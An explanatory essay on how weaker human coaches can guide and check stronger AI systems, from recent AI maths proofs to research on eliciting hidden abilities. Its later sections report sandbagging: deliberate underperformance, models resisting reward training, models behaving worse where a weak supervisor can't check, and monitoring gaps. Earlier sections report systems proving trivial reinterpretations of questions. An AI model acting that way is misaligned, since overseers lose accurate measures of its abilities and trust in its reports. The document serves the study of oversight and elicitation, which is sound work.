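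According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Pagano guided both the original discovery and the later work. But if the order of events in the paper is right, his largest contribution came after the main proof. Before that, the team mostly persisted and set a harder target. Choosing that target took no special insight, because Cohen and Lenstra had named the number 2 four decades earlier.

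Pagano is a weaker coach only in that Cogentic found a proof that he, like everyone else, had not. He is otherwise an expert, and wrote his doctorate under Lenstra himself, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026). An amateur could have asked for the exact value, but would probably not have extracted a general method from a 191-page paper.

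The best evidence that his guidance mattered is that the three extra results followed from his general version of the method. However, Aletheia2 had helped him work out that version, and nobody tried giving the agents the original proof and asking them to extend it. Cogentic can also work without human guidance. Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026) reports that a week earlier, Google had published six papers that Cogentic wrote with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt, including one on a new factoring algorithm.

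### Repairing and improving proofs

People can also help a stronger system by doing a step they are better at. Marc Lackenby, an Oxford mathematician, used Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician on an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of group theory problems. AI Beat (2026) reports that the system wrote a proof, one of its reviewing agents found a gap, and Lackenby realized how to fill it. The system then completed the proof.

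PixelMind AI gives a different account, in which the reviewing agent missed a flaw in the first draft and Lackenby both found and repaired it. It adds that the reviewing agents tended to approve proofs that looked the way they expected. Either way, the proof was incomplete before Lackenby intervened and complete afterwards, which is more direct evidence of his contribution than there is of Pagano's. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also let the system keep trying to fix the proof alone.

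An AI system can also find an idea that people then use better than it did. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

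### An amateur's single prompt

Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, is a much weaker coach than Pagano or Lackenby. In April 2026 he gave ChatGPT a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Each number a contributes 1/(a log a) to the set's score, so {4, 6, 9} scores about 0.32. Erdős had guessed that the highest possible score gets close to 1 if every number in the set is large.

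Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had worked on the problem for seven years, according to BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026). Price was trying Erdős problems on the model, as he sometimes did, and knew none of this history. "I didn't know what the problem was," he says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

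Price sent a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to heise online's *Creative solution*. The prompt's text is in pr337h4m's forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. He told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of whether it could write creative proofs, and asked for a complete proof or disproof. The model worked for 80 minutes.

The prompt contains no mathematics apart from the problem itself. The ban on searching may have helped by keeping the model from learning that the problem was unsolved, or from following approaches that had already failed. A specialist might have steered it towards one of those approaches. But nobody has reported testing how often the model solves the problem without Price's instructions.

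Price couldn't judge the result, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge. According to ChatAI's *A 23-Year-Old Amateur Used ChatGPT to Crack a 60-Year-Old Math Problem*, Barreto saw that it was important and contacted Lichtman and the mathematician Terence Tao. Lichtman called the raw proof "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it. Together they shortened the argument and sharpened the result. Lichtman and Price co-wrote *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), which cites a version of the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

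Price therefore chose the problem, supplied a prompt, and had a way to reach people who could check the answer. The choice was partly Erdős's, since Price took the problem from a list. His skill at prompting is easy to overrate, because people who try such problems without success don't make the news. If a model could solve 3% of the problems on a list, somebody who gave it 30 of them would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one solution, regardless of the prompt.

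### Comparing the pair with the model alone

Tao warns that such successes don't come from controlled studies. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's (2026) summary of his argument in *FrontierMath Erdős*, companies announce successes but not failures, and it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the systems. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore tested five models without guidance on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

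A guided system would have to beat these baseline scores. Researchers could give the same models the same problems and budget, with a specialist guiding some attempts and an amateur guiding others. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the unguided success rate on easier open problems is probably higher. Cogentic's six papers also suggest that unguided systems can do much more with a better arrangement of agents, a larger budget or both.

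*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), is an early controlled study of people working with a model. Participants who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it.

That encouraging result may not hold for stronger models. A person can improve on an unreliable chatbot by noticing answers that make no sense, but a better model gives fewer of them. The person may then spoil more answers than they fix, as weaker AI editors often did, partly because of anchoring.

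### Choosing goals and improving execution

In chess, the rules set the goal, so a person can help an engine only by finding better moves or choosing which positions to play. Stephen and Cramton did both in 2005, but both kinds of help became less useful as engines improved. In mathematics, Pagano's team could still ask for an exact value when the agents had proved only a bound, and Pagano could ask whether the method worked for other primes. Neither request required anyone to be better than Cogentic at writing proofs.

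Someone also has to make sure that the system is pursuing the intended goal. The Decoder reports on 200 answers from a Google DeepMind system that mathematicians could clearly grade:

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Mathematically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

In the second group, the system had interpreted the question in a way that made it trivial. So among the 63 answers with correct mathematics, about four in five failed because the system had tried to prove the wrong thing. Someone who understood the question could have pointed this out without being able to solve it. Finding the errors in the 137 wrong answers, however, could take expertise.

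Copying a problem from a list takes less skill than deciding which problems belong on it. Bloom, a professional mathematician, picked his 68 problems from 652. A weaker coach who borrows goals from experts can get impressive results, as Price did, but one who invents them may direct a very capable system toward something trivial or impossible.

Cogentic separates managing the work from doing the mathematics. A coordinating agent splits a problem into several directions and assigns them to other agents, which write proofs. Reviewing agents assume that every step is wrong until they have shown it is right. 新智元 reports that the coordinator isn't allowed to guess the answer or favor an approach, and only assigns resources and looks for gaps in coverage. It runs on the same model as the other agents, so this isn't an example of a weaker coach, but a weaker coach might suit the job.

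A proof checker can do much of the checking, but it can't verify that a theorem is the one somebody wanted. If an AI system does its own translation of a question into Lean, it can write a trivial version and prove that instead. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this by giving every model the same fixed set of conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean.

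## When the performer may be holding back

Viswanathan Anand agreed with Dvoretsky's advice to slow down and think, but kept moving quickly. A correct diagnosis helps little if the performer doesn't act on it. Most coaching relies on the performer wanting to improve and responding honestly. That is usually a safe assumption with an athlete who has chosen to work with a coach, but less safe with an AI system.

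### Trust and motivation in sport

Sports psychologists often describe the coach-athlete relationship by its closeness (which includes trust), commitment, and cooperation. Trust could matter a great deal to a weaker coach, who can't settle an argument by demonstrating the skill. *Impact of coach ethical leadership on athlete satisfaction and organizational commitment* argues that athletes who trust their coach are more likely to see criticism and hard training as fair and well meant. This claim is part of the paper's reasoning for a hypothesis, not one of its results.

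*Systematic review and meta-analysis of Chinese coach leadership and athlete satisfaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined 26 studies covering 7,121 athletes. Coaches' leadership behavior had a moderate positive association with athlete satisfaction and team cohesion, neither of which measures performance.

In *Research on coach-athlete relationship and team performance based on 3Cs theory*, a study of 1,566 athletes from several sports, Pan and Sui (2025) found that a coach-athlete relationship one standard deviation better was associated with team performance about 0.56 standard deviations higher. The path through athletes' engagement with their sport had a coefficient of only 0.09, so extra motivation doesn't seem to explain most of the link.

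Winning may also improve the relationship, because athletes who are winning tend to think well of their coach. Or a coach who plans practice well may earn both good results and the athletes' respect. A cheerful athlete may also give high ratings to everything on a questionnaire. *The association between coach-athlete relationship and self-reported task, contextual, and overall athletic performance* separates research on athletes' feelings, self-rated performance, and objective measures such as a shuttle run, but itself relies on self-ratings. The typesetters who improved by more than half when offered a bonus are more direct evidence that motivation matters, at least for people who have stopped trying to get better.

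Athletes seem to care whether a coach is competent. In *Antecedents and consequences of South African female athletes’ trust in the coach*, Mashilo and Kubayi (2024) found that athletes' trust in their coach correlated with the coach's perceived competence (0.53), integrity (0.51) and fairness (0.50). When the researchers put all the factors into one equation, only fairness still predicted trust, and only weakly. Athletes who think a coach is fair probably also think the coach is competent, so the equation can't separate the two very well. But an athlete can think a coach is competent without thinking the coach would beat them in a match.

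### Why a model might score badly

A language model has no career to advance or place on a team to lose, so how thoroughly it works on a question depends on its training and the prompt. When it scores badly, the prompt may have been poor, the model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but withhold it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, a term from competitive sport, where someone might lose games on purpose to qualify for a weaker division.

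*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give good answers. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might work.

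In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to. It had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). But *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* describes an experimental setting in which a large Mistral model underperformed without being told to. Most experiments on hidden abilities instead train or instruct a model to do badly.

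### Recovering a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to see what a model can do, then measure how much of that ability they recover without it.

Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject also helped in others, even when each subject had its own password.

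The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the performer became better than Llama, as in weak-to-strong training. But it often stayed far below its level with the password, and adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Even demonstrations from the model the performer had learned to imitate slightly raised its score on two of four tasks, which surprised the researchers.

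A coach who can't demonstrate a skill may still recognize a right answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the model, imitating a weak model, produced too few right answers to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reward-based training failed on models trained specifically to resist it, while training on example solutions quickly recovered the ability.

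Most users have to rely on prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting and training as ways to draw out an ability that models hid, and found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They gave four ordinary models an incentive to answer MMLU's general-knowledge questions wrongly, then tried to recover the right answers.

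| Model | Prompted to do badly | With five example questions and answers in the prompt | After fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning for Qwen, barely helped two of the other models, and made Mistral worse. Someone who tried only prompting would have badly underestimated three of the four models.

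Some of the low scores are evidence of ability. Guessing would get about 25% on these questions, but Llama got 16.5%. On a set of school science questions, it got only 6.5%. Unless many of its answers were in an invalid format, Llama must have recognized right answers and avoided them.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had trained to hide an ability. Two models locked with a password scored 51% and 58% when given five examples in the prompt, but only 18% to 39% after fine-tuning. Two others had undergone circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when the password is missing. Those models did better with fine-tuning, scoring 29% to 58%, compared with 27% and 28% with prompting. Fine-tuning may have done poorly on the password-locked models because it used few examples and the questions were multiple-choice, a format for which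 Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples. Fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run.

Other methods change the model's internal workings. Niyigaba and colleagues compared how parts of the network worked together when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed, then switched off the parts whose connections had weakened most. This recovered some of the hidden ability and lowered the model's scores when answering honestly by at most 1.25 points. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that another internal method recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance of two Mistral models, but only 44% for a Gemma model.

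The simplest internal method is to add random noise to a model's parameters. This normally makes a model worse, but the noise-injection experiments showed that it can improve an underperforming one, probably by disrupting whatever suppresses the right answers. Like a content-free prompt, noise contains no information about the task, so any real improvement must come from ability the model already had. The method is far from reliable, though. With noise, the two password-locked Mistral models scored under 16% and the two circuit-broken ones about zero.

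### Telling hidden ability from missing ability

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could tell which models were holding back. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. It also gave some models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. It classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three that had not been trained to underperform.

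The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test recovered the full ability of every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A large gain after one demonstration suggests that the model already had the ability, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding it, because the original prompt may have been unclear.

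These demonstrations came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model, so the result is little evidence of what weaker coaches can do. The demonstrations also had to match the task. Training on tests where a model was already doing its best didn't recover the ability it was hiding on others, and Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations weren't very effective when they came from a subject in which the model wasn't hiding its ability. So even a coach with excellent examples may miss a weakness they don't suspect.

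### Worse behavior where the supervisor can't check

A model might also behave well only where its supervisor would notice misbehavior. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in weak-to-strong training, where a weak model taught a stronger one to choose the more harmless of two replies. In some runs the researchers added a conflicting goal, either by rewarding harmful choices directly or by also training the stronger model to prefer helpful replies. The stronger model then made mistakes on some cases it had got right without the conflicting goal.

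Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether these new mistakes fell where the teacher could have recognized them. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They then calculated

deception score = new mistakes on cases that only the student knows / all new mistakes

If the conflict causes 100 new mistakes, and 30 are on cases that the student knows and the teacher doesn't, the score is 0.3. When the models predicted people's preferences, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially with the weakest teacher. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Using only the teacher's confident, correct labels didn't lower the scores, but putting a medium-sized model between teacher and student lowered them somewhat.

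"Deception" is too strong a word for this result. A score of 0.2 means four fifths of the new mistakes fell outside the cases that only the student knew. Mistakes scattered at random would also produce a positive score, and a higher one for stronger students, because there are more cases that only they know. Yang and colleagues checked this for one teacher and found that the score grew faster than the number of such cases. Even so, a teacher's labels are probably least reliable on cases it doesn't know. The student's training towards harmlessness would then be weakest on those cases, and a conflicting reward could easily outweigh it without any intent to deceive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in students trained without a conflicting goal, whose mistakes may come from wrong labels.

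Whatever the cause, a supervisor that checks only the cases it understands will overestimate how well the student behaves on the rest.

### What a failed attempt shows

A tennis coach can watch the serve as well as where the ball lands. The nearest equivalent with a reasoning model is to read the steps it writes before it answers. Coaches may learn less from these steps in future, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, so it will probably keep growing. A coach who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether the model misread the question, made a slip or avoided the right answer.

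A coach's failure to raise a score is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent. How weak depends on how often the coaching would have worked if the ability were there. Let p be the probability, before coaching, that the model has the ability, and let r be the probability that coaching brings it out if so. Assume also that coaching never raises the score of a model without the ability. After a failed attempt,

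probability that the model has the ability = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the performer is holding back. If the coach would draw out the hidden ability 95% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If the coach would succeed only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44% after a failure, so we have learned very little. Trying ten similar prompts doesn't help much either, since they will probably all fail for the same reason.

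Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities give an estimate of r, because researchers know that the ability is there and can count how often a method finds it. But abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many examples as models that had learned to hide it later.

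They also cite a real case, Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, which involved training the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. In their own experiments, training on weaker demonstrations had often left models well short of their full ability, so Claude 3 may have been more capable than its test scores suggested.
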